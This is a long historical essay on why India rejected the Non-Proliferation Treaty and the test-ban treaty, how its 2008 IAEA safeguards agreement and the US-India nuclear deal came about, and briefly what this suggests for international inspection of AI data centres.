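# India's refusal of unequal nuclear treaties, its 2008 safeguards agreement, and what they imply for AI inspections

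## The nuclear treaties, the inspectors and India's place outside them

India's safeguards agreement allows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects nuclear plants worldwide, to inspect the civilian facilities on a list that India drew up itself. The plants that India kept off the list stayed closed to inspectors. The agency's Board of Governors approved the agreement on 1 August 2008, and it has been in force since 11 May 2009 as document INFCIRC/754. India had set off nuclear explosions in 1974 and 1998, and it had refused both the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 as unequal. A state in that position could buy very little nuclear fuel or equipment abroad. The agreement was part of a bargain that reopened this trade to India.

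"Safeguards" here means the accounting, measurement and inspection the IAEA uses to check that a state has not turned nuclear items to military use. A plant outside this system is "unsafeguarded", whether it makes electricity or bomb material.

### Where bomb material comes from

Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms by neutrons. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms, and in a fissile material this chain reaction can sustain itself. The most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The main constraint on building a bomb is a lack of usable material, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a primer from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Nuclear controls therefore concentrate on the plants that produce this material.

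Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which, unlike uranium-235, cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes (forms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons) behave almost identically. A typical light-water power reactor needs fuel enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers usually want 90 percent or more. The same machines can enrich uranium to any of these levels, so the operator of a commercial enrichment plant can reconfigure it to produce weapon material.

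Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but almost every reactor makes it, whether or not the operator wants it. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after further nuclear changes, becomes plutonium. According to *What are fissile materials?* by IEER, a research institute in the United States, this plutonium can't be used for energy or weapons while it is still in the spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant has to separate it chemically first. This chemical separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, although the radiation forces operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding. A state with a reactor and a reprocessing plant therefore has the two installations it needs to make plutonium for bombs.

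Composition distinguishes civilian plutonium from military plutonium only up to a point. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 93 percent plutonium-239, and operators get it by removing fuel from the reactor early. Fuel that stays in longer, as in ordinary power production, builds up more plutonium-240, which can set a weapon off too soon. The Union of Concerned Scientists rejects the claim that power-reactor plutonium is therefore harmless, because even a bomb that fizzled could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and a state with advanced weapons skills could design around the problem without losing yield. If that is right, composition mainly affects how convenient it is to build a weapon, not whether one can be built.

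A fast breeder reactor brings the two uses closer still. India has one, the 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam in Tamil Nadu, and the Press Information Bureau's *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026) gives the government's account of how it works. The core burns a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides. A blanket of uranium-238 surrounds the core, and fast neutrons escaping from the core turn some of it into plutonium-239, so the reactor can produce more fuel than it consumes. India wants breeders because it has little uranium and a great deal of thorium, which reactors can convert into another fissile material, uranium-233. Its long-term plan has three stages: heavy-water reactors fuelled with natural uranium, then breeders running on plutonium recovered from the first stage's spent fuel, then reactors that use uranium-233 bred from thorium. Each stage depends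 on reprocessing. The plan might one day free India from uranium imports, but it also creates stocks of separated plutonium and the plants to handle them.

An inspector can learn rather little from how a building looks. The IAEA mostly tracks the nuclear material. Its inspectors check a plant's records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

### The two classes of NPT member

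A state's obligations under the NPT depend on whether it is classed as a nuclear-weapon state. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and there were 186 of those in 2022, according to Liou's article *Legally bound* in the IAEA's bulletin.

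Non-nuclear-weapon states have the heavier obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promise not to make nuclear weapons or acquire them from anyone (Article II), and they must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities (Article III). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them (Article I). They keep their own weapons, and no article requires them to admit inspectors.

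In return for renouncing weapons, the non-nuclear-weapon states get a right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge (Article IV). All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI), but the article sets no deadline, and its wording is the same for a country with no nuclear weapons as for one with thousands.

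India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states. The treaty therefore counts it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many weapons it builds, and it could join only by giving them up and opening all its nuclear material to inspection. Moving the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any one of the five could block it.

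The treaty also affects countries that have not joined it. Article III forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. India never signed the treaty, but most of its potential suppliers had, so the rule applied to their sales to India.

A member may leave the treaty on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and North Korea, which left in 2003, are outside the treaty today, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years*. All but South Sudan have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it.

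### Three kinds of safeguards agreement

IAEA (2021) explains that a country's duty to let inspectors in comes from a separate agreement with the agency, not from membership, and that three types of agreement are in use.

| Agreement | Who signs it | What it covers | Who chooses the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT or in regional nuclear-weapon-free zones | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Nobody: the state must declare all of it |
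| Item-specific | Today India, Israel and Pakistan, none of them in the NPT | Only the material, facilities and equipment specified under the agreement | The state, by agreement with the IAEA and often at a supplier's insistence |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states | Nuclear material in facilities that the state offers | The state offers a list and the IAEA picks from it |

The item-specific form is the oldest. Before the NPT, safeguards typically applied to a particular sale, because the seller of a reactor wanted assurance that the buyer would not use it for bombs. The model text still in use, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, dates from 1968. Comprehensive agreements, based on a model that the IAEA's Board approved in 1971, have since replaced item-specific ones nearly everywhere. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*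 (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Five of these states had voluntary offer agreements, three had item-specific agreements, and the other 183 had comprehensive ones.

Comprehensive and item-specific safeguards differ in purpose as well as coverage. The IAEA's web page *Safeguards agreements* describes comprehensive safeguards as a check that no material goes to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Under an item-specific agreement, the state promises not to use the listed items for such explosives or to further "any military purpose". This ban is broader, but it applies only to the listed items.

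The five nuclear-weapon states already have weapons and may keep them, so inspecting a few of their civilian plants under a voluntary offer cannot show that they are not making bombs. The inspections still have practical uses. Liou notes that the IAEA safeguards large amounts of plutonium in the United Kingdom, and that when a nuclear-weapon state ships material to a country under comprehensive safeguards, inspectors can work more efficiently by measuring and sealing the cargo before it leaves.

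India's agreement is legally item-specific, but it resembles a voluntary offer in that a state with a weapons programme decides which plants to put forward. The IAEA's annual conclusions therefore cover only the listed items. For 2024, the agency found that the items "to which safeguards had been applied" in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This finding gives no assurance about any other plant in those countries.

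### The Additional Protocol, the suppliers and the test ban

An Additional Protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in 1997, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were found in two states with comprehensive agreements. The full text gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear industry, short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and the right to take environmental samples. By mid-2025, 144 states, including India, had a protocol in force, but only a state with a comprehensive agreement has to accept the whole model text.

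The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an association of 48 exporting governments, formed after India's 1974 nuclear explosion. It sets common conditions for nuclear trade by consensus, and each government applies them through its own law. Since 1992 the group has asked non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards before they can buy. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists exceptions for supplies essential to the safety of existing plants and for contracts made by 3 April 1992. India does not belong to the group and could not have accepted comprehensive safeguards while keeping its weapons, so it needed an exemption to enter the market, which the group granted in 2008.

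The CTBT bans all nuclear explosions. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, lists 187 signatories. The treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first, and nine of them have not. The nine include the United States, Russia and China, which have signed the treaty, and India, which has not signed it. The network for detecting tests is already operating, with 293 certified stations at the end of 2025.

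### Chronology, 1965 to 2026

- 1965: A year after China's first nuclear test, India and seven other states submit a memorandum on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It becomes the basis of UN Resolution 2028, which, as IDSA's *NPT@50*, from a New Delhi think tank, recounts, calls for a treaty without loopholes and with mutual obligations.
- 1968: The United States and the Soviet Union present a joint draft with the 1967 cut-off date. The UN General Assembly backs the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4. India is one of 21 states that abstain, and the roll-call that the IAEA printed in its bulletin that year has France, Brazil and Spain among the others.
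- 1970: The NPT enters into force on 5 March.
- 1974: India explodes its first nuclear device. The main suppliers begin the meetings that become the NSG, and publish their first guidelines in 1978.
- 1995: The NPT's members extend it indefinitely on 11 May.
- 1996: India blocks consensus on the CTBT at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Australia takes the text to the General Assembly instead, as UNODA's *History of the Treaty* relates, and the Assembly adopts it on 10 September.
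- 1998: India carries out five nuclear tests in May.
- 2005–2006: India and the United States agree on the outline of a nuclear deal, and India publishes its Separation Plan, which divides its facilities into those it will open to inspection and those it will not.
- 2008: The IAEA's Board approves India's safeguards agreement on 1 August. In September the NSG exempts India, citing commitments that Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) records, among them the separation of civilian facilities. The US Congress then approves the bilateral agreement, a step that the Stimson Center (2018) counts among the landmarks in India's relations with the NPT.
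- 2009: The safeguards agreement enters into force on 11 May. By January 2023 the IAEA has published eleven additions to the list of facilities, all of them dated in IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.
- 2014: The IAEA publishes India's Additional Protocol in July.
- 2026: The Kalpakkam breeder starts its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April. Work on it began in 2004 with a target of 2010, according to IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), a note from an independent panel on fissile materials. On 22 May the NPT's review conference ends without an agreed document, for the third time in a row, as Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports.

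India rejected the nuclear rules but still let inspectors into some of its plants. This interests people who work on AI governance because international inspection of the data centres behind advanced AI would require persuading states that had little say in the rules.

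## Why India refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban

India's diplomats argued that new countries would keep acquiring nuclear weapons as long as the existing nuclear powers kept making them. They distinguished horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries, from vertical proliferation, the growth and improvement of existing arsenals. They considered the NPT and the CTBT ineffective and unfair because the treaties stopped only the horizontal kind. Secret papers from 1968 and the later recollections of India's test-ban negotiator show that officials also had other reasons, and that they did not believe every argument they made.

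### Resolution 2028 and the draft treaty

UN resolution 2028 of November 1965 gave India the standard by which it judged every later draft of the NPT. Its five principles came from the memorandum of India and its non-aligned partners, and IDSA lists them:

1. The treaty should have no loopholes that let states proliferate.
2. It should strike an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations.
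3. It should be a step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.
4. It should have workable provisions to make it effective.
5. It should leave states free to agree on regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of their territories.

India relied mostly on the first three. Its diplomats read the first as covering nuclear powers that expanded their arsenals as well as states that acquired their first bomb.

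In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put a common draft before the Geneva committee that was negotiating the treaty. V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate, went through it article by article on 28 September. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967) contains his full speech. Trivedi recalled that British and French delegates had warned in the 1950s that more countries would build bombs unless the existing powers stopped production. France then built them in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States, too, had long treated a halt to the production of bomb material as the first step. The draft reversed this order by prohibiting weapons to the states that had none, while the only provision for the others was a few hopeful lines in the preamble. Trivedi saw no balance between "a platitude on the one hand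 and a prohibition on the other".

As a remedy, he proposed a freeze under which every party, nuclear or not, would undertake to manufacture no nuclear weapons from then on, while existing stocks would stay as they were. He also found gaps in Article I, which bans passing nuclear weapons to others. It did not stop one nuclear power from helping another to make bombs, or from stationing its own on an ally's territory and training the ally's troops to use them.

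Other delegates had told India to be realistic, since the nuclear powers would never accept a freeze. Trivedi answered that it was just as unrealistic to expect unarmed states, some of them under nuclear threat, to be enthusiastic about a treaty that made them less secure. Romania's delegate, who spoke next, also wanted the treaty to put precise legal obligations on the nuclear powers.

Trivedi asked for less on disarmament itself than India's later rhetoric suggests. He accepted that the nuclear powers were not ready to write a disarmament programme into the treaty. Instead, he proposed an article that would affirm their resolve to take meaningful measures and be linked to the treaty's review conference. The final NPT came fairly close to this, with a good-faith promise in Article VI and a review conference every five years. India nonetheless dismissed Article VI in 1968 as an "imperfect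 obligation with no sanction behind it" (quoted by IDSA). India's main unmet demand was the freeze, and without it Article VI was the only promise the nuclear powers made about their own arsenals.

### The NPT objections in public and in private

By April 1968 the treaty text was going to the General Assembly, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had to instruct its delegation. M. A. Husain, who had followed Trivedi as India's representative in Geneva, sent her a top-secret assessment on 11 April. A committee of senior officials discussed it, and P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, wrote instructions based on that discussion on 20 April. Both men assumed that India would not sign, and their papers let readers compare what India said publicly with what its officials thought.

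Trivedi had centred India's case on vertical proliferation, the growth of existing nuclear arsenals. In *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, Husain (1968) called India's posture on this issue "purely tactical" and said it carried little conviction. He wrote that most governments thought the treaty concerned the spread of weapons to new countries, and that a halt to the nuclear powers' production belonged in another treaty. Even Romania and Brazil, the draft's most ardent opponents, had offered no amendment requiring such a halt, he noted. He advised India to keep using the argument anyway, to justify its decision.

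Husain thought more highly of the demand for a firmer link to disarmament, since the treaty's preamble already mentioned the subject. To strengthen that link, Italy, Romania, Spain and West Germany wanted automatic reviews every five years, Burma wanted a right to leave if disarmament stalled, and Spain also wanted the treaty to last only 20 years. India could hardly oppose improvements it had called for itself, so Husain proposed welcoming them and adding that they did not go far enough. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, adopted this plan before anyone had moved the amendments and remarked that it was safe to predict that the proposals would fall short.

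India objected that only one class of state would have to accept inspection. Trivedi proposed an amendment deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the safeguards article. He would have confined inspection to enrichment and reprocessing plants, but said India would accept more if the same rules covered everyone. Universal rules had a potential drawback for India, because they would have brought inspectors to its own reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Mumbai. *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sarkar 2012) reports that the plant was operating by 1964.

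In private, Husain wanted the inspection point mentioned only lightly. The United States and Britain had offered to open their peaceful plants to inspection, with an exception for national security. He thought the offer was close to worthless because a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. Pressing the matter would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union, which refused to offer even that much. His criticism applies equally to the list of civilian plants that India drew up for its 2008 agreement.

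Article IV of the treaty protected civilian nuclear power, and Husain reported that most countries were satisfied with it. On peaceful technology, India objected to the rules on nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as mining and earth-moving. Both superpowers were then exploring these explosions. The draft banned non-nuclear-weapon states from carrying them out and promised those states the benefits through the nuclear powers instead. Indian delegates in Geneva called this "atomic apartheid" and a commercial monopoly. Trivedi said India would accept international regulation to ensure that nobody stockpiled weapons under cover of such research, provided the regulation applied to all countries.

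Of India's objections, the one to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions has held up least well. Husain himself told the prime minister that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable", yet India relied on it when it described its 1974 explosion as peaceful. *India and the NPT* (Weiss, 2010) recounts that Raja Ramanna, one of the bomb's designers, admitted in 1997 that there had been nothing peaceful about it. Weiss, an American non-proliferation specialist, adds that no country ever took up the treaty's offer of peaceful nuclear explosions as a service, and that the United States and Russia both concluded that conventional explosives work just as well.

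Security guarantees mattered to India because of China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962, had tested a bomb in 1964 and would not sign the treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain proposed a Security Council resolution, with declarations of their own, about helping a non-nuclear member of the treaty that came under nuclear attack or threat. Husain listed the weaknesses:

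- The promise covered only states that joined the NPT.
- It declared an intention and bound nobody.
- It added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter.
- It turned on "aggression", a word that no one had defined.
- A veto could paralyse the Security Council before it acted.
- The three powers did not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons against states that had none.

Despite these serious defects, Husain advised against publicly asking for a stronger guarantee. If India dwelt on the Chinese threat, the nuclear powers might conclude that a stronger guarantee would persuade it to sign the treaty, and Indians might become frightened enough to demand a bomb. He also wanted to avoid harsh words or a hostile vote, in case the guarantee one day proved useful against China. Haksar therefore told the delegation to vote for one paragraph of the resolution and abstain on the rest.

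Haksar opened his instructions by saying that India should judge the NPT as it judged all political events, "in terms of our own interests". He named broad interests, including a halt to the arms race, freedom to develop nuclear energy, and protection from a hostile neighbour that the treaty would leave armed. He recalled that India had refused the peace treaty with Japan because it was unequal, and described the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one more source of fear in a divided world. He wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone, but that having them was "neither necessary nor desirable".

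India's tactics were cautious. Its delegation was to avoid polemics, not mention Pakistan and not lead any move to delay the treaty. Husain had a further reason to be tactful towards France, which was also staying out of the treaty and might one day supply India with nuclear technology. In June 1968 India abstained instead of voting against. IDSA interprets the whole episode as India using idealist language while pursuing its national interest, including keeping a nuclear option. The papers support much of that reading, though Haksar explicitly denied that the refusal was simply about keeping options open.

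### The test ban of 1996

India had wanted the CTBT. In 1954, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a halt to nuclear testing, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the UN resolution that led to negotiations. The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, which had succeeded the 1960s committee and made every decision by consensus. The January 1994 mandate called for a ban that would contribute to both nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation "in all its aspects". India appealed to this mandate much as it had earlier appealed to resolution 2028.

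Unlike the NPT, the test ban treaty applied the same ban on nuclear explosions to every member. India therefore had to argue that the ban would affect countries unequally.

India's first demand was a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within a set period. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history by a disarmament research institute, records that India submitted three papers on this and related points in the first week of the 1996 session. The Western nuclear powers thought India was preparing to refuse the treaty, and they barely discussed the demand. The negotiators accepted only one item from the language India proposed that January, a line under which review conferences would check progress on the aims in the preamble.

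Arundhati Ghose, India's ambassador, rejected the draft on 20 June, in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She said countries had ignored the non-binding disarmament language in earlier treaties, so India wanted an obligation in the body of this one. She also cited India's security more openly than her predecessors had. She said India would accept no restraint on its capability while others refused to give up their weapons, and that its neighbours were continuing their own programmes. In August she said India had never insisted on a particular date and would have accepted a commitment to start negotiations, with the aim of finishing in a reasonable time.

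India also objected that the draft banned only nuclear explosions, and wanted it to ban all tests, whatever the technique. Weapons scientists can learn a good deal from the methods the draft permitted. In a subcritical test, they subject bomb material to high explosives but use too little of it, or compress it too weakly, to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. They can also simulate explosions on computers and study fusion with lasers. The United States had already announced a series of subcritical tests in Nevada. Ghose predicted, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), that such methods would lead to a new generation of weapons.

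India had a point that a ban on explosions would preserve the advantage of the countries that had tested most. Simulations depend on data from earlier explosions, and by the end of July 1996 France had carried out 210 tests and China 45, while India had carried out one.

The United States replied that the ban would also stop the nuclear powers from developing whole classes of weapon, because nobody would rely on an X-ray laser or a miniature warhead that had never been tested. John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, listed such weapons in January. Both sides could be right, since a state may be able to maintain and refine old designs without testing but still be unable to trust radically new ones. India's alternative would also have been much harder to verify, because the treaty's monitoring stations can detect explosions but not computer simulations.

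### The entry-into-force clause and the blocked consensus

India might have let the treaty pass without signing it. ACRONYM interprets Ghose's June speech as an offer to stand aside, provided that the treaty could take effect without India. Britain, China, Russia, Pakistan and Egypt wanted the five declared nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan all to join before it took effect. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, proposed a more flexible formula on 20 June, but Britain and Russia rejected it at once. Article XIV of his 28 June text required 44 listed states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

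Ghose called this an attempt at duress and a breach of the principle that states join treaties by consent. The American arms control director described Ramaker's choice as a fair estimate of a possible compromise (*Statement from Arms Control Director on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Negotiations*, 1996).

Article XIV made India answerable for the treaty's failure and exposed it to pressure from every state that wanted the ban. "Duress" still seems too strong a word, because the clause did not bind India to anything and India could go on refusing. The United Nations' *Conference Welcomes 23 New Members* (1996) reports that Mexico's delegate had raised a different concern a week earlier, that a list of states whose ratification was required might be discriminatory because it ranked their interests above those of other countries. By requiring India's ratification, the clause also gave India a veto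 over the treaty's entry into force.

India's account of the timing is only partly accurate. Foreign minister I. K. Gujral told parliament that the clause had appeared suddenly on 28 June, after India had announced its refusal and withdrawn its stations from the monitoring network (Gujral 1996, *Statement re*). The list of 44 was new, but the May draft already contained a similar condition, and Ghose had objected to it on 20 June.

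India's final grievance was about procedure. Ramaker had declared the negotiations over in June, and countries that wanted to reopen the preamble or Article XIV were told it was too late. But in August the United States and China agreed to change the inspection rules so that an on-site inspection would need 30 votes on a 51-member council, and Ramaker put the change into his final text of 14 August. This infuriated India, whose own proposals had failed.

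It then used the consensus rule at each stage:

- In the negotiating committee India opposed the treaty text and also refused to have it attached to the committee's report. The report went forward on 16 August with a statement that there was no consensus.
- The full Conference adopted this report on 20 August, and Ghose said that India would not let the Conference send the treaty to the General Assembly in any form.
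- On 22 August many delegations asked to send the General Assembly at least the report. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1996) has Pakistan, Mexico, Brazil, Egypt and China all in favour. Iran raised procedural objections, and India blocked the move.

Australia got around India's veto by announcing the same day that it would take the text to New York as a national proposal. India's UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, complained to reporters that others were the ones breaking the rules (United Nations, 1996). The General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. Ghose said that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force while Article XIV stood. Thirty years later it has still not entered into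 force, although India is only one of the nine holdouts.

### The 1998 tests and "nuclear apartheid"

The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to have nuclear weapons, led the government that ordered the five tests of May 1998. Pakistan answered with six tests about two weeks later. The Security Council called on both countries to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states.

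The prospect of a test ban had helped to bring India's tests forward. Weiss argues that India's advocates of the bomb feared a permanent second-class status. The NPT had been extended indefinitely in May 1995, China tested within days, and a test ban would soon prevent India from testing new warheads for its missiles. Ghose (2015) confirms much of this from the Indian side in *India and the CTBT negotiations*, a speech she wrote for Indian scientists. She says scientists and security officials feared being "trapped" in a treaty that would end India's nuclear option, and she thought this was a major reason for the decision to oppose it. She also thought Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had probably joined the negotiations to buy time for testing.

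Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* later in 1998. His essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid", repeated a comparison Indian delegates had made thirty years earlier. Singh argued that the five recognised powers rely on nuclear weapons for their safety and many other countries rely on an ally's, while India had no such protection and faced two neighbours with nuclear capabilities. He added that the NPT's indefinite extension had made the privilege of the five permanent. If nuclear weapons provide security for those states, he saw no principle that would make them illegitimate for India. He wanted the world either to disarm or to accept that all states have an equal claim to security.

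Singh's essay exposes an inconsistency in the nuclear powers' position, but it also changes India's own. Trivedi and Haksar had used equality as a reason for everyone to stop, whereas Singh used it to justify one more state's weapons. Pakistan could make the same argument about India, as could any other state with a nuclear-armed rival. Ireland had argued the opposite in 1958, in a UN resolution that Weiss quotes, on the grounds that more nuclear states would increase tension and make disarmament harder. By that reasoning, limiting nuclear weapons to five states may be unfair but still safer than allowing every state to have them.

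### Principle or interest

Stephen Ledogar, the US disarmament ambassador, called India "insincere" on the day it rejected the test ban and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL, 1996). Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued that India had always turned down regional limits with Pakistan on the ground that it would accept only global measures that also bound the nuclear powers, yet had now refused a global measure too. He added that India had not insisted on a disarmament timetable when it sponsored the call for negotiations in 1993.

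Weiss describes a "dual track" of developing nuclear weapons while advocating disarmament, which goes back to the start of India's programme. He quotes Ramanna's recollection that Homi Bhabha, the programme's founder, wanted India to prove its capability first and talk of "a world without nuclear weapons" afterwards. The contrast was sharpest in the 1990s. In June 1995 India told the International Court of Justice that using nuclear weapons was unlawful under any circumstances, even in reply to a nuclear attack, and that making them was therefore unlawful too. Three years later it tested five nuclear devices, and Weiss reports that it had produced the plutonium core for at least one of them in 1981.

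Sarkar reads the years in between more favourably. India could have built an arsenal straight after its 1974 explosion, but it did not. She thinks this inaction, which lasted at least until India began its missile programme in 1983, challenges the assumption that any state able to make a bomb will make one. The 1981 core weakens her case but does not quite refute it, since a country can prepare components without deciding to deploy weapons.

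India answered the charge of insincerity by saying it had repeatedly offered to accept rules that applied to everyone. Trivedi's proposed freeze of 1967 would have stopped India from ever making a bomb while China kept the ones it had. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi proposed that all states eliminate their nuclear weapons in stages by 2010. After the 1996 vote, India said it would pursue a convention against the use of nuclear weapons. In the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), Shah reminded reporters that India had just ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons for all its members.

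The ratification is better evidence than the proposals because it committed India to something. A country risks little by making an offer that the other side is certain to refuse, and Husain's note shows that officials knew the proposals would be refused. Ghose conceded that many people doubted India's sincerity about disarmament. She said India had never seriously studied how disarmament might work in practice and had always insisted on keeping its own nuclear option open. She still thought the test ban's lack of any serious commitment to disarmament was perhaps the major reason India rejected it, partly because officials believed India would be safer in a world without nuclear weapons.

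That belief makes it hard to tell whether India refused the treaties out of principle or self-interest. A state without the bomb benefits from a rule that also binds a hostile neighbor that has it. Haksar saw no conflict between principle and interest in 1968. India seems to have consistently ranked a world in which nobody had nuclear weapons first, a world in which India could have them too second, and a world in which China had them and India had promised not to last. The NPT offered only the last of these. The arguments about peaceful explosions and vertical proliferation were weaker, as Husain's own account shows, and served mainly to defend a decision the government had already made.

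Whether the treaties were unequal does not depend on India's motives. The NPT gives different rights to two classes of state and requires inspection of only one. Romania, Brazil, Iran and Mexico voiced some of the same criticisms without sharing India's plans. The case against the CTBT is less clear-cut, because its text treats members alike and the inequality lies in what each had learned from earlier tests.

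Whether India's objections were sincere matters for judging if a fairer treaty would have brought it in. A fairer NPT was unlikely to do so. Husain wrote that no possible amendment could change the basic bargain in Articles I and II, and his colleagues had decided in advance to find the other improvements insufficient. In 1996, a looser entry-into-force clause in the test ban would probably have avoided India's veto but not secured its signature.

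### India's position in 2026

India has signed neither treaty. It still maintains, as Singh told parliament in May 2000, that it cannot join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state but that its policies are consistent with the obligations the treaty places on nuclear-weapon states. Weiss objected in 2010 that this comparison was incomplete, because the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty had renounced further tests and had apparently stopped making plutonium for weapons, while India was still building up its arsenal.

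India has voluntarily refrained from nuclear testing since 1998 but has not accepted the CTBT's legal ban. Joining the NPT would still require India to give up its nuclear weapons, but signing the CTBT would not.

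## How India and the United States reached a deal, 1974 to 2008

India lost most of its foreign nuclear trade because of its nuclear explosion of 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had provided heavy water for it, and India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. The test surprised Washington, partly because American intelligence had not been looking for signs that India was preparing one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Over the next two decades the supplier countries adopted rules that shut India out. Between 2005 and 2008 the United States persuaded them to make an exception for India.

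### How the suppliers closed the market

An American embargo alone would have achieved little, because other countries sold reactors too. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, describes the trouble the United States had with France and West Germany when it tried to stop exports to sensitive states. The exporters needed a common rule, so they set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to agree on one. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes Kissinger, then US secretary of state, as a slightly reluctant but very influential founder, and reports that France cooperated.

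The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The act set two main conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. A non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept comprehensive safeguards before it could buy American nuclear goods, and exports had to stop if it exploded a nuclear device.

The law conflicted with an existing promise to supply India with nuclear fuel. American firms had built two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, that ran on American enriched uranium. The 1963 agreement behind them was unusual in guaranteeing the fuel, for 30 years according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. After 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license further shipments, and President Jimmy Carter overrode it. In September 1980 the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop 38 tons of uranium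 from going to Tarapur. Blocking the sale required both chambers, and the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. These were the last American shipments.

Tarapur kept running on fuel from other countries. By late 1979 Washington had settled on France as a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet, according to *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a history of the American exemptions for India. China and then Russia supplied the fuel after France stopped. The episode showed India that a foreign legislature could rewrite the terms of a signed contract, which probably helps explain why its negotiators later pressed so hard for fuel guarantees.

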